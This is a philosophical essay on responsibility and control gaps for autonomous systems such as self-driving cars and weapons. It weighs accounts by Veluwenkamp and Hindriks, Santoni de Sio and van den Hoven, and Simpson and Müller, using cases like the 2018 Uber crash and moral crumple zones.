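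Premise 4 applies the general principle that nobody has a reason to do the impossible. For example, you have no reason to jump over the moon, however much good it would do. The principle is plausible but open to dispute. A woman who has lost all her money arguably still has a reason to repay a friend's loan, which would explain why she ought to apologise and start saving. If so, perhaps someone could also have a reason to blame when there is nobody to blame.

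Even if the principle is true, it does not establish that anyone deserves blame, which the argument requires. It implies only that if we have a reason to blame someone, we are able to blame someone, and people are able to blame the innocent. Suppose that a self-driving car kills a cyclist, and the cyclist's brother blames Nina, who wrote the braking software and did her job perfectly. He is able to blame her. When we call it impossible to blame Nina, we mean that blaming her would be unjustified.

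They could reach their conclusion more directly from the word "fitting". Blame has a target. The guest's resentment fits the host because of what she did, and it is hard to see how resentment could fit an event without fitting anyone who caused it. If blame is fitting only when it fits someone, and a machine is the wrong kind of target, then blame cannot be fitting when no human being deserves it. This argument works for machines and needs no premise about reasons. It does not work for corporations, because Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a corporation can deserve blame when every employee has an excuse, which satisfies both halves of their definition.

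### Definitions that escape the argument

An argument about what is fitting can refute only people who define the gap in those terms. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich does not. On his 2019 definition, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote, there is a responsibility gap when:

1. a merely minimal agent does x;
2. no one is responsible for x; and
3. if a human person had done x, that person would be responsible for it.

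A minimal agent can form beliefs, make decisions and act, but it is not a moral agent. The first two conditions describe what happened, and the third describes what would have been true if a person had done the same thing. None of them implies that blame is fitting, so they don't contradict each other. If an autonomous weapon kills surrendering soldiers, all three may well hold.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that Himmelreich makes an "anthropomorphic mistake". They see no reason why our judgement of a machine should depend on what we would think of an adult. Young children would be a better comparison, because they also lack moral agency and we do not blame them.

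The three-year-old who hands the guest the cake supports their point. If his mother had handed it over, knowing about the nuts, she would have been responsible. So if nobody else was at fault, Himmelreich's definition seems to imply a gap, yet no one would think anything had gone wrong with morality. Gaps in Himmelreich's sense exist, but many of them are harmless.

However, nobody appoints a three-year-old to do an adult's job. An army that sends an autonomous weapon in place of a soldier has removed a person who could have been responsible, so it is natural to compare the weapon with the soldier. The comparison does not prove that anyone deserves blame for the deaths the weapon causes, but it does mean that the army should justify the replacement.

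In *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under the leading theories and how much we should attribute according to our firm intuitions. Such a mismatch is not a contradiction either, because intuitions can be wrong. Anyone who dismisses these gaps has to explain why the intuitions are wrong in these cases.

### Accidents and indirect blame

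Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the explanation is that people overlook how often a bad outcome is nobody's fault. People can be blameless because they have a justification, not only because they have an excuse or an exemption. For example, a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house does nothing wrong if his mother needs urgent care.

They also think people overlook blame at a distance, like that of the drunk driver. This kind of blame can fall on someone other than the person who did the harm. For example, if you sabotage a car and its owner crashes, you are to blame.

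With artificial agents, this indirect blame usually belongs to the enablers, the people who design, make, maintain or regulate a system without operating it. If a factory's safety officers forget to install a vital safeguard, and a machine fails and injures a worker, the safety officers are to blame. The operators have an excuse, because safeguards were not their job. A self-driving car has no operators, but its engineers may have been just as careless as those safety officers.

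The same reasoning weakens the philosopher David Copp's argument about corporations. He describes a corporate wrong for which every member has an excuse or a justification. Since it seems implausible that nobody is to blame, he concludes that the corporation itself must be a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that the corporation might respond only to its own interests, in which case no intuition about blame could make it a moral agent. If wanting someone to blame were enough, the same argument would prove that an autonomous weapon is a moral agent.

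Their diagnosis works quite well for Sparrow's weapon. The officer could not foresee that it would kill these particular soldiers, but she knew when she sent it out that it might do something of the kind. If that risk was acceptable, the deaths were an accident. If it was not, she is to blame for taking it, unless she had an excuse. In that case, we can ask whether the people who approved the weapon are to blame.

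Veluwenkamp and Hindriks consider it another anthropomorphic mistake to find this too little blame for the deaths on the grounds that a soldier who shot the same men would be a war criminal. They seem to be right. A nurse who carelessly gives a patient a fatal dose is less to blame than one who deliberately poisons him, although the patient dies in both cases, and we do not think the first case leaves any blame unassigned.

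### What a control gap is

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose the *control gap* in place of the responsibility gap. An agent has this gap if and only if its causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or imitate. Causal control is the power to perform an action or bring about a result. Moral control is their name for guidance control, which they use to avoid committing to the details of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons should at least behave as if it could.

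It is odd to speak of a shortfall between two different kinds of control, but they make the definition easier to apply by connecting it with risk. On their view, an agent has a control gap exactly if it exposes others to a morally unacceptable risk. If r is the risk it imposes, and r* is the highest acceptable risk for an agent of its type, it has a control gap exactly if

r > r*

The limit can be stricter for machines than for people. We might forgive a driver for reacting a little slowly, since everyone does, but not accept a similar weakness in a car if its makers could have removed it. A car can therefore be safer than the average driver and still have a control gap.

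Veluwenkamp and Hindriks illustrate the idea with two drivers. The drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has weakened his ability to notice reasons and react to them in time. The gap exists from the moment he sets off, even if he gets home without hitting anyone. The other driver is sober and careful but has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. She is not to blame, and they infer that the risk she imposed was acceptable, however tragic the result.

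That inference does not hold in general. The host with the mislabelled cake was also blameless, but the risk to her guest was far too high. Or suppose a car's brakes fail once in every hundred stops because of a fault that no test could have revealed. Nobody is to blame for selling or driving the car, but no one who learned about the fault would call the car acceptably safe.

The inference also shows how much their theory still depends on blame. They want us to think about risk instead, but they judge the sober driver's risk acceptable by first deciding that she was not to blame. An engineer needs another way to find r*, because she has to know the required level of safety before the car has hit anyone. Their paper leaves this to the context and to regulators.

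### A duty to be able to do one's duty

If control gaps are dangerous, someone ought to prevent them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the *duty of moral control*. People have this duty for themselves, and enablers have it for the machines and organisations they create. It is a second-order duty because it requires one to make sure one can fulfil one's other duties.

They compare it to an idea van den Hoven introduced in 1998. In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, he worries that people who rely on computers to help them think may achieve more than before, but become so dependent that they can no longer work out for themselves what is right or account to others for what they have done. He argues that users and computing professionals have a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that they can adequately fulfil their ordinary responsibilities.

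Van den Hoven returns to this idea in a handbook chapter, *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*, where he discusses the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one. Engineers tend to reply that someone should have designed the railway differently. This does not solve the puzzle, but it is a sensible reply from anyone who wants to prevent such deaths. Van den Hoven appeals to the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus's principle that we ought to act so that, if we ought to do X and ought to do Y, we can do both. On his reading, we should also prevent situations where other people cannot do what they ought to do.

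The example of the airline pilot and his collision-avoidance system shows why the duty to check a system beforehand matters. If people have a duty to do something only when they can do it, a pilot whose cockpit prevents him from responding correctly in an emergency has no duty to do so at that moment. If he also had no earlier duty to check the cockpit, its bad design would release him from his duty altogether.

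The check is supposed to protect the pilot's first-order duties, such as keeping his passengers safe. It is less clear how the idea applies to a machine that nobody operates. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write as if a machine with a control gap were prone to violate first-order obligations of its own. But they also hold that only moral agents can bear moral responsibilities, and their working hypothesis is that machines are not moral agents. On that hypothesis, a car has no duty to stop for pedestrians, so its engineers cannot have a duty to help it fulfil one.

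The engineers have an ordinary first-order duty of their own not to expose pedestrians to excessive risk. A second-order duty suits semi-autonomous cars and organisations better, because these include a driver or an employee whose duties a designer can make easier or harder to fulfil.

### Blame returns in the opposite direction

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want to concentrate on risk, but their theory has clear consequences for blame. Enablers who leave a control gap have failed in a duty. In principle, they are directly to blame for the gap, even if it never causes an accident, and indirectly to blame for any accident it does cause.

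This reverses the role that guidance control had in Fischer and Ravizza's theory:

| | In a person | In a machine that should imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance control is missing | She has an excuse or an exemption | Its enablers may be to blame |
| Guidance control is present | She is open to blame if she does wrong | Any harm it does looks like an accident |

In an organisation, a control gap can excuse some people and count against others. Bad management may leave the staff short of supplies or put them under so much pressure that they make mistakes. The staff then have an excuse, and the managers are to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we should suspect a control gap when enablers, such as these managers, are to blame and operators, such as these staff, are not.

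When a drunk driver swerves, his lack of control would excuse him if he had not caused it himself. With a machine, someone else caused the lack of control, so the excuse applies to the machine and the blame to that person.

The requirement on systems is therefore still related to blame, in the way that a building code is. If a balcony collapses, an investigator will check whether it met the code. If it did not, the builder will have to explain why, and if it did, we are more inclined to think the collapse was an accident. The code specifies what builders owe to the people who will stand on their balconies, but not what makes a builder a responsible agent. For that we still need something like Fischer and Ravizza's original condition, applied to the builder.

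As with balconies, the inferences can fail. Someone can still commit murder with a car that has excellent control by deliberately covering its sensors. A control gap does not guarantee that anyone is to blame, although Veluwenkamp and Hindriks write that in an artificial agent it "will be due to a failure on the part of its enablers". Da Silva mentions self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably have predicted, and the car with the undetectable brake fault is one example.

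Whether such a car has a control gap depends on how we measure risk. If risk means the danger the car really poses, the car has a control gap even though its developers did nothing wrong. If risk means only the danger the developers could have known about, a control gap always involves some fault, but this car has no control gap. That result is strange, because engineers still have to repair the car. It is better to use the real danger and accept that a control gap is only evidence of fault. To decide whether the developers are to blame, we must also ask what they knew and what they could have found out.

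### What blame does for victims and for the careful

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are confident that nobody can use artificial agents to escape blame, because someone who sets up a machine to do wrong so that no one can blame him is to blame for doing that. They are right that he deserves blame, but he may not receive it.

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), a study of how ordinary people assign blame for harm done by AI systems, describes a concern that these systems may shield people from blame they deserve. If passengers blame a self-driving car, the executives who rushed its testing may never have to explain themselves. Even people who want to blame the right person may have trouble identifying that person. Sven Nyholm argues that automated cars collaborate with the people who can control and update them, so they do not threaten human responsibility. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap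 and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that several people may contribute to what a car does without obviously collaborating, and that the worry about gaps in responsibility is then still justified.

Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that we should replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a *control misalignment* is a failure to distribute control properly. Suppose a company keeps perfect records of who approved a dangerous braking system. It has a control misalignment but no difficulty finding out whom to blame. If it had bought the system from twenty suppliers and kept no records, it would have both problems, and better records would solve only the epistemic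 one.

This is more conciliatory than the incoherence argument because it treats finding the person to blame as a real problem, alongside the problem of control. It may not satisfy everyone, though. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes four kinds of responsibility, and it rejects both dismissing the responsibility gap as a false problem and reducing it to just one of its dimensions.

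Victims may need to know whom to blame even if they do not want to punish anyone. The guest in hospital resents the host until he learns about the label, and then becomes angry with the baker instead. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that people make sense of what happened to them partly by sustaining or withdrawing such attitudes as they learn more, and that machines can disrupt this process. A cyclist might want to know whether the car that hit her was careless or did not care about her, but perhaps neither is true of a car. In addition to her injuries, she may then suffer a "hermeneutic" harm, to her understanding of what happened.

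According to *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, this can happen whether or not responsibility gaps are real. So it doesn't count against the claim that there are no such gaps, but it does mean that reducing risk is not enough. Even if every self-driving car is acceptably safe, some will occasionally hit a cyclist, and she will still want to understand why. People hit by falling branches have nobody to resent either, but they are less likely to feel that the tree made a decision about them. A good explanation of what the car did might help the cyclist more than knowing who was to blame.

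*Find the Gap* is about those whom victims might blame. An autonomous system cannot feel anything when a victim reproaches it. The people who work on the system could, but large organisations often place them where its victims cannot reach them or demand an answer. *Find the Gap* calls this a "vulnerability gap". Closing a control gap would not close the vulnerability gap, since an engineer can make a car very safe without ever having to face anyone it injures.

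Some victims do want punishment. Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* discusses what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", in which people strongly want to punish somebody for what a robot did, but nobody is an appropriate target. A tax or compulsory insurance could compensate victims, but many people would probably find that insufficient. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could fairly reply that wanting to punish someone is not a reason to do so. Still, designers and lawmakers have to account for this desire, because people who cannot find a guilty person may punish an innocent one, such as a driver who was supposed to supervise the car but had no real chance to intervene.

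*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces much of the disagreement to an old question about how much the reactive attitudes matter to responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks start from conditions such as moral agency, control and knowledge, and ask whether anyone meets them. If nobody does, resentment is a mistake, however natural. Followers of Strawson start from the attitudes and are less willing to set them aside. But even for Strawson, responsible people are the *appropriate* targets of resentment, so a victim's anger alone does not make anyone responsible.

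Blame can also encourage engineers to be careful, and this may be the easiest of its functions to replace. The British authorities can withdraw a self-driving car's authorisation when it no longer meets the standard, without proving that anyone deserves blame. Encouraging care therefore depends little on whether philosophers can close the responsibility gap.

### What tracking adds to safety

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted meaningful human control both to prevent unreasonable risks and to keep human responsibility from disappearing. If tracking only helps prevent risks, an engineer might reasonably ask why she needs it, since she already has other ways to make machines safe.

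Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap. Two increase the control that an artificial agent has or imitates, by turning it into a real moral agent or by giving people meaningful control over it. The other two reduce how much control it needs. Engineers can add safety barriers, such as software that limits the financial risks an employee can take, or a backup generator that limits the damage from a power cut. Regulators can change the circumstances, for example by requiring drones to stay away from built-up areas.

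Tracking is a condition of meaningful human control, which is only one of these methods. If a fence reduces the risk as much as a more responsive machine would, their theory gives us no reason to prefer the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the machine and the fence track reasons together, like the self-driving car and its separate lane. But if everything that reduces risk counts as improving tracking, tracking becomes hard to distinguish from safety.

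Requiring a system to track reasons differs from limiting its risk, because a machine can satisfy a limit on risk by doing nothing. A hospital drug cabinet that locks whenever two records disagree may never release a fatal dose, but it will leave some patients in pain all night. A system that tracks reasons must respond to reasons for opening the cabinet as well as reasons for keeping it shut.

Two systems can also be equally dangerous overall without being equally good. Two self-driving cars could be equally likely to kill someone, but one endangers everybody slightly, while the other mostly endangers people in wheelchairs because its makers trained it on pictures of people walking. The number of expected deaths doesn't distinguish the cars, but the tracking condition does, because a person in the road is a reason to brake whether or not she is walking, and the second car often fails to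 respond to that reason.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks can accommodate these cases because they want risks to be *morally* acceptable and are concerned about ethical violations as well as injuries. They could count the patients' pain as a harm and the danger to wheelchair users as an injustice. But whoever sets the limit has to use moral reasons to decide how much an injustice matters compared with a death, and which harms a machine ought to prevent. So tracking adds a good deal to safety if safety just means fewer injuries, but if it means the absence of any morally unacceptable risk, its definition already depends on those reasons.

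A further question is whether the machine itself has to respond to those reasons, or only the people who make its rules. A regulator can consider privacy, noise and the danger of a crash, and then forbid drones to fly near houses. A drone can obey that rule without responding to any of these considerations itself. But the rule would also stop a drone from bringing a defibrillator to a man in one of those houses whose heart has stopped. The regulator could add an exception for emergencies, but she will not foresee every case that needs an exception.

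How much a system needs to track therefore depends partly on how well people can predict the situations it will face. A lift needs to respond to little more than its buttons, its load and anything blocking its doors. A robot that looks after people in their homes will meet situations its designers didn't imagine, and it will have to respond to the reasons in them or find someone who can.

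## Does meeting the requirement ensure that someone is responsible?

Suppose a system responds to the relevant reasons as reliably as anyone could ask, and at least one person understands it and accepts that others may hold her to account for it. If the system then injures someone, must somebody be responsible? Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim so, since they offer these two conditions only as necessary ones. But they want to keep human responsibility from disappearing, so it matters how much the conditions help to preserve it.

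Meeting the requirement ensures that someone is responsible only if no system could meet it without someone being responsible. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to show that it doesn't. The answer also depends on what "responsible" means, and blame is the easiest sense to begin with.

### A fleet of cars and its permitted mistakes

The numbers in this example are invented. A fleet of self-driving cars encounters pedestrians 200 million times a year. Regulators require the cars to respond correctly in 99.999% of these encounters, so they allow

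200,000,000 × 0.00001 = 2,000

misses a year. This is the kind of reasonable threshold that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have in mind when they say that a system can track reasons without being perfect. About one miss in a hundred injures someone. Consider four versions of the same year:

- (a) The cars miss 1,000 pedestrians and injure ten of them. The company tested the cars as carefully as anyone could expect, and nobody did anything wrong.
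- (b) An engineer discovers that a software update makes the cars slower to recognise people pushing prams. His bonus depends on releasing it on time, so he hides the fault, which adds 100 misses.
- (c) A shop starts selling a winter coat that the cars' sensors cannot detect, for a reason that no sensible test would have revealed. The cars miss 3,000 pedestrians before anyone could have found the cause.
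- (d) The cars miss 3,000 pedestrians because of the same coat, but this time people had been reporting the problem to the company for months and nobody read the reports.

| | Misses | Does the fleet meet the standard? | Is anyone to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| (b) | 1,100 | Yes | Yes |
| (c) | 3,000 | No | No |
| (d) | 3,000 | No | Yes |

All four combinations of compliance and blameworthiness are possible, so neither determines the other. Case (a) shows that tracking alone does not ensure that anyone is to blame. An inspector also cannot tell from the number of misses whether anyone was negligent, because that number is the same in (c) and (d).

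The standard is based on the total outcome of 200 million encounters, whereas blame depends on what a particular person knew and did. In case (b), the hidden fault injures about one extra person. That person can rightly blame the engineer, and the fleet's good record that year does not weaken the complaint.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that if an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues does something wrong, his good record does not give him a "moral discount" or turn the wrong into an accident. They are criticising Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, whom they interpret as treating any harm from a machine with an acceptable level of risk as an accident. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp could answer that nobody should accept a risk that exists only to protect someone's bonus. That seems right, but it means that we cannot determine which risks are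 acceptable from a single limit for the whole fleet.

Case (c) is more controversial, because some philosophers think there is nearly always someone to blame when a machine goes wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, argue that losing control of a machine does not excuse the person who chose to use it. They compare that person to a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. Their argument relies on what the driver knew, and they accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm, as with the coat.

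### Simpson and Müller on tolerated failure

Even if nobody did anything wrong in case (a), it may seem unacceptable to allow machines on the road that will injure people without anyone being to blame. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend this kind of permission in reply to Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons. They begin with the example of a bridge.

A bridge has a required degree of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its *tolerance level*. If a driver takes a seven-ton lorry over a bridge marked as safe for five tons and it collapses, he is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and probably so is the official who inspected it. But if the bridge falls after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, nobody is to blame for the deaths, because building a bridge to withstand such rain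 would have been a waste of money. If the engineers built the bridge to a legal standard that was too lax, and had no reason to suspect this, Simpson and Müller think responsibility for the loss may lie with the public.

They call the result a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". Morality requires a certain degree of reliability, and nobody is to blame for failing to provide more. The system's makers may still owe something to the people it harms. Simpson and Müller discuss a company that sells an antimalarial drug, knowing that it makes some patients hallucinate. If it is acceptable for one patient in a thousand to hallucinate, a single patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug meets the standard. The company is responsible for the hallucinations and may have to compensate the patient, but it is not to blame for selling a drug that is worth having. Similarly, the car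 company in case (a) might owe compensation to all ten people.

Weapons are a harder case than bridges and medicines because the civilians they endanger have not agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller require an autonomous weapon to put civilians at less risk than they would face if only human soldiers were fighting, and at as little risk as is technologically feasible.

They do not think it is enough to reduce the total number of deaths. Suppose that 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that we expect 40 deaths. The philosopher James Lenman compared the first two of these policies, and Simpson and Müller added the third:

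| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe to make others safer. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone better off. Simpson and Müller say that autonomous weapons could resemble G, because soldiers who stay at home would face no risk and civilians might face less than they do now. Reducing everyone's risk equally would be fairer, but no weapon could do that.

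The fleet in case (b) meets the regulators' standard but not Simpson and Müller's second demand, which they think morality requires. Without the engineer's deception, the cars would have missed 1,000 pedestrians, so 1,100 was not as low as was feasible. If regulators adopted this stricter standard, compliance and blamelessness would coincide more often, because a company would usually breach it only when somebody could have done better. But inspectors could no longer check compliance just by counting misses. They would have to find out what the company could have achieved, which is a large part of finding out whether anyone is to blame.

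In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accept that some harms for which nobody is to blame are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they doubt that Simpson and Müller have a fair way of deciding which ones. We know roughly what reasonable care means for someone who builds a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for someone who builds a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore think it is close to begging the question to say that nobody is to blame so long as everyone took reasonable care. This is a good objection, because case (a) is easy only if we stipulate, as I did, that the company was careful enough, which a court would have to decide.

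They also object to the words "technologically feasible", which they think encourage people to let engineers decide how safe the weapons should be. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors to judge whether another doctor was negligent, because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. This objection is less fair to Simpson and Müller, who say explicitly that setting a tolerance level involves moral judgement. They want public authorities to regulate these weapons and to license them only after thorough testing. Still, officials will have to ask engineers what is feasible, and those engineers may work for the manufacturer.

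Another objection is that engineers have little incentive to improve on current technology if they only have to match it. Simpson and Müller partly anticipate this and concede in a note that the law might save lives by making someone liable for every failure, even when nobody is morally to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that legal liability is enough. A rich company can afford to pay, and liability does nothing about reckless conduct that happens to cause no provable harm. If the engineer's fault in case (b) had happened to injure nobody, he would still have done wrong, but there would have been nothing to compensate.

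### Eligible for blame without being at fault

Suppose the car company has a safety officer. She knows what the cars can and cannot do, has the authority to take them off the road, and accepts that anyone they injure may hold her to account. She meets the tracing condition on her own. If the year goes as in case (a), the fleet also meets the tracking standard, and ten people are injured although no one is at fault. So meeting both conditions doesn't ensure that someone is to blame.

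Tracing is meant to ensure that someone is *eligible* for blame, like Fischer's candidates for praise and blame, rather than *at fault*. The 2021 paper's version of the tracing condition explicitly requires a person who recognises her role as a "potential target" of legitimate responses. Lauwaert and Oimann similarly use "morally responsible" to mean that someone is a rightful candidate for praise or punishment, even if neither follows. If that is all we mean by "responsible", a system that meets the tracing condition does have a responsible person, but she may have done nothing to deserve blame.

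Philosophers who seem to disagree about who is responsible for what a machine does sometimes mean different things by "responsible". Lauwaert and Oimann hold that the owner of a self-driving car is responsible if it hits a cyclist, because he knew that such accidents happen and chose to use the car. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to a similar view about people who knowingly deploy such machines. They argue that a man who goes on holiday knows he might be robbed, but is not responsible for the robbery if he takes due care. The comparison is imperfect, because the man endangers only himself while the car endangers other people, but Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke are right that knowing about a risk does not by itself put anyone at fault. The car owner may be eligible for blame, as Lauwaert and Oimann say, without having done anything wrong.

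Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, makes the distinction explicit. She imagines Jacinta, whose self-driving car takes a detour past a park, where the shadows of the trees prevent its sensors from detecting a small child who runs into the road. By the time they do, the car gives Jacinta too few seconds to take over, and it hits the child. On Porter's view, the harm is *attributable* to the people who took part in the decision to delegate the driving to the car, including those who designed and approved it and the person who used it. That means it makes sense to judge them morally for the injury, even though they had no control over it at the time. Porter treats whether they are also *blameworthy* as a separate question.

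Porter sets a low threshold for blame. People who delegate a task to a machine are blameworthy if they were negligent, but they can also be blameworthy if the machine's purpose does not justify the risk. Suppose that the fleet in case (a) exists only to drive around the city displaying advertisements. The cars could meet the tracking standard, and the safety officer could understand them perfectly, but it might still be wrong to risk injuring ten people a year for advertising. Neither condition requires anyone to consider whether the system's purpose justifies its risk.

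Tracing may also fail to ensure eligibility. Suppose a junior technician understands the cars as well as anyone and expects people to be angry with her if they fail, but has no authority to keep any car off the road. She seems to satisfy the 2018 version of the condition, though it would be unfair to blame her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that a person must *understand* that others may have legitimate reactions towards her, and she cannot understand this unless it is true. This reply excludes the technician, but it means we must know whether blaming someone would be legitimate before we can tell whether she meets the condition. The 2021 version improves on this by also requiring that the person have the capacity to do what her role demands.

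### When nobody knows enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which the tracing condition fails although nobody means any harm. The programmers of an autonomous weapon know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. The programmers meet one part of the tracing condition and the commanders meet the other, but no single person meets both. The paper concludes that the weapon is not under meaningful human control, and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

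The case is a reply to people who think that official procedures are enough to prevent such gaps. Mark Roorda had argued that if commanders follow a procedure such as NATO's for choosing targets, the weapon will do what they intend, and if they don't follow it, they are culpable, so someone is responsible either way. But ordering a commander to follow a procedure doesn't make her able to follow it. According to Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, a general would have to consider many things before launching an autonomous weapon, including how accurate and powerful it is, whether it can obey the laws of war in that particular place, how much supervision it needs, whether her staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could take control of it, and how well its operators are trained.

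However, someone may still be to blame when such a weapon kills the wrong people. If the programmers knew that it could not tell soldiers from farmers and didn't warn anyone, they did something wrong, whatever they believed about their role. If they did warn the army, whoever decided to send the weapon to commanders without training them may be to blame. Nobody is to blame only if all these people have an excuse. This could happen if the programmers wrote a clear manual and the army provided the best training available, but the commanders misunderstood the weapon in a way no one could have predicted.

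Tracing is therefore not necessary for blameworthiness either. Disasters that involve no autonomous machines often have the same structure. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. As Lauwaert and Oimann recount, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights that might have alerted the captain. Perhaps none of these people understood the whole situation. Lauwaert and Oimann think that several were responsible, and that the difficulty was establishing how responsible each was.

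### Moral crumple zones

An organisation can also respond to the demand for a responsible person by putting someone in a position where she will take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had only limited control, and this protects the technology and the companies behind it.

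One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the automation handed much of the control back to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

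Although the official investigation described a combination of causes, American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish does not deny that they made mistakes, but she points out that the two younger pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, supervising automation that left them little practice in flying by hand. Airbus already knew about the problem with the sensors and was beginning to replace them.

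Under certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies the combination of pilot and autopilot. If that combination fails, the autopilot has still worked correctly, so only the pilot can be faulted. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, although computers now do much of the flying.

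Moral crumple zones do not appear after every accident. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, partly because it indicated that it had not delivered doses when it had. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish suggests that the technicians avoided blame because the public learned about the overdoses slowly, after months of investigation, and because the technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident is sudden and dramatic and they seem to have had a chance to prevent it.

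The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018, was an accident of this kind. Uber was testing the car with a safety driver behind the wheel. Its software failed to recognise a woman crossing the road with her bicycle, and the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time, were switched off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged her. She may well have deserved some blame, as police believed she had been watching television on her phone. But Uber ran the car without its automatic braking and relied on one person watching the road to brake instead.

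The Uber driver could have known that the car might fail, and that people would hold her to account if it did. So if the tracing condition were just a checklist, she would meet it, and Uber could say that it had a responsible person in every car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly intend more than this, because they want designers to find out whether drivers can do what they are asked to do. A company that took this seriously would have had to consider whether anyone can stay alert for hours while a machine drives. The condition can help prevent moral crumple zones, but a company that only wants to be able to name a responsible person can use it to create one. The British Automated Vehicles Act would make it harder to use a driver in this way, because it generally gives her immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself.

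### Four kinds of responsibility

Blame is only one of the things people want when they ask who is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility and argue that AI can create a gap in each. They think meaningful human control can help with all four, but they do not claim that it guarantees any of them.

The first is *culpability*, or being to blame for doing wrong. They want to preserve it because blame encourages people to be careful, helps victims get compensation and gives their anger a legitimate target. On their account, tracing helps avoid both scapegoating and impunity, because it requires that someone have the capacities that would make it fair to blame her.

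They think tracking helps by drawing attention to people we might overlook. Designers who want a system to respond to the right reasons first have to list everyone whose plans and goals affect what it does. For the Arizona crash, this list would include Uber, which wanted to develop its technology by testing unfinished features on public roads, and the state authorities, who allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. The paper considers it fair, at least at first sight, to attribute some culpability to both. Such a list is clearly useful, but it was possible to make one for a car that did not respond to a woman in the road. The help in finding culpable people therefore comes from the investigation, not from the system meeting the tracking condition.

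*Moral accountability* is the duty to explain one's reasons to others when they ask. Often they do not mean to blame anyone, as when a friend asks why you turned down a job. According to the paper, these conversations are valuable partly for their own sake, because explaining ourselves is part of being a reflective person and having relationships. They also build trust and encourage people to think about how their actions affect others. AI can interfere with this, for example when a doctor uses a program to make a diagnosis and cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient.

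Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that tracing requires such a doctor to remain able and motivated to understand the program and explain her decision. The 2018 version requires only that at least one person involved with the system has the right understanding. That person could be an engineer whom the patient will never meet, but moral accountability requires that the patient can ask the person who understands.

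The doctor might know how often the program is wrong, and which patients it tends to misdiagnose, without knowing why it found a tumour in this patient's scan. She could still explain why she trusted it and what else she checked. That may be enough, since the patient is asking for her reasons and not only for an explanation of the program's result. The paper argues that making algorithms explainable is neither necessary nor sufficient to close these gaps.

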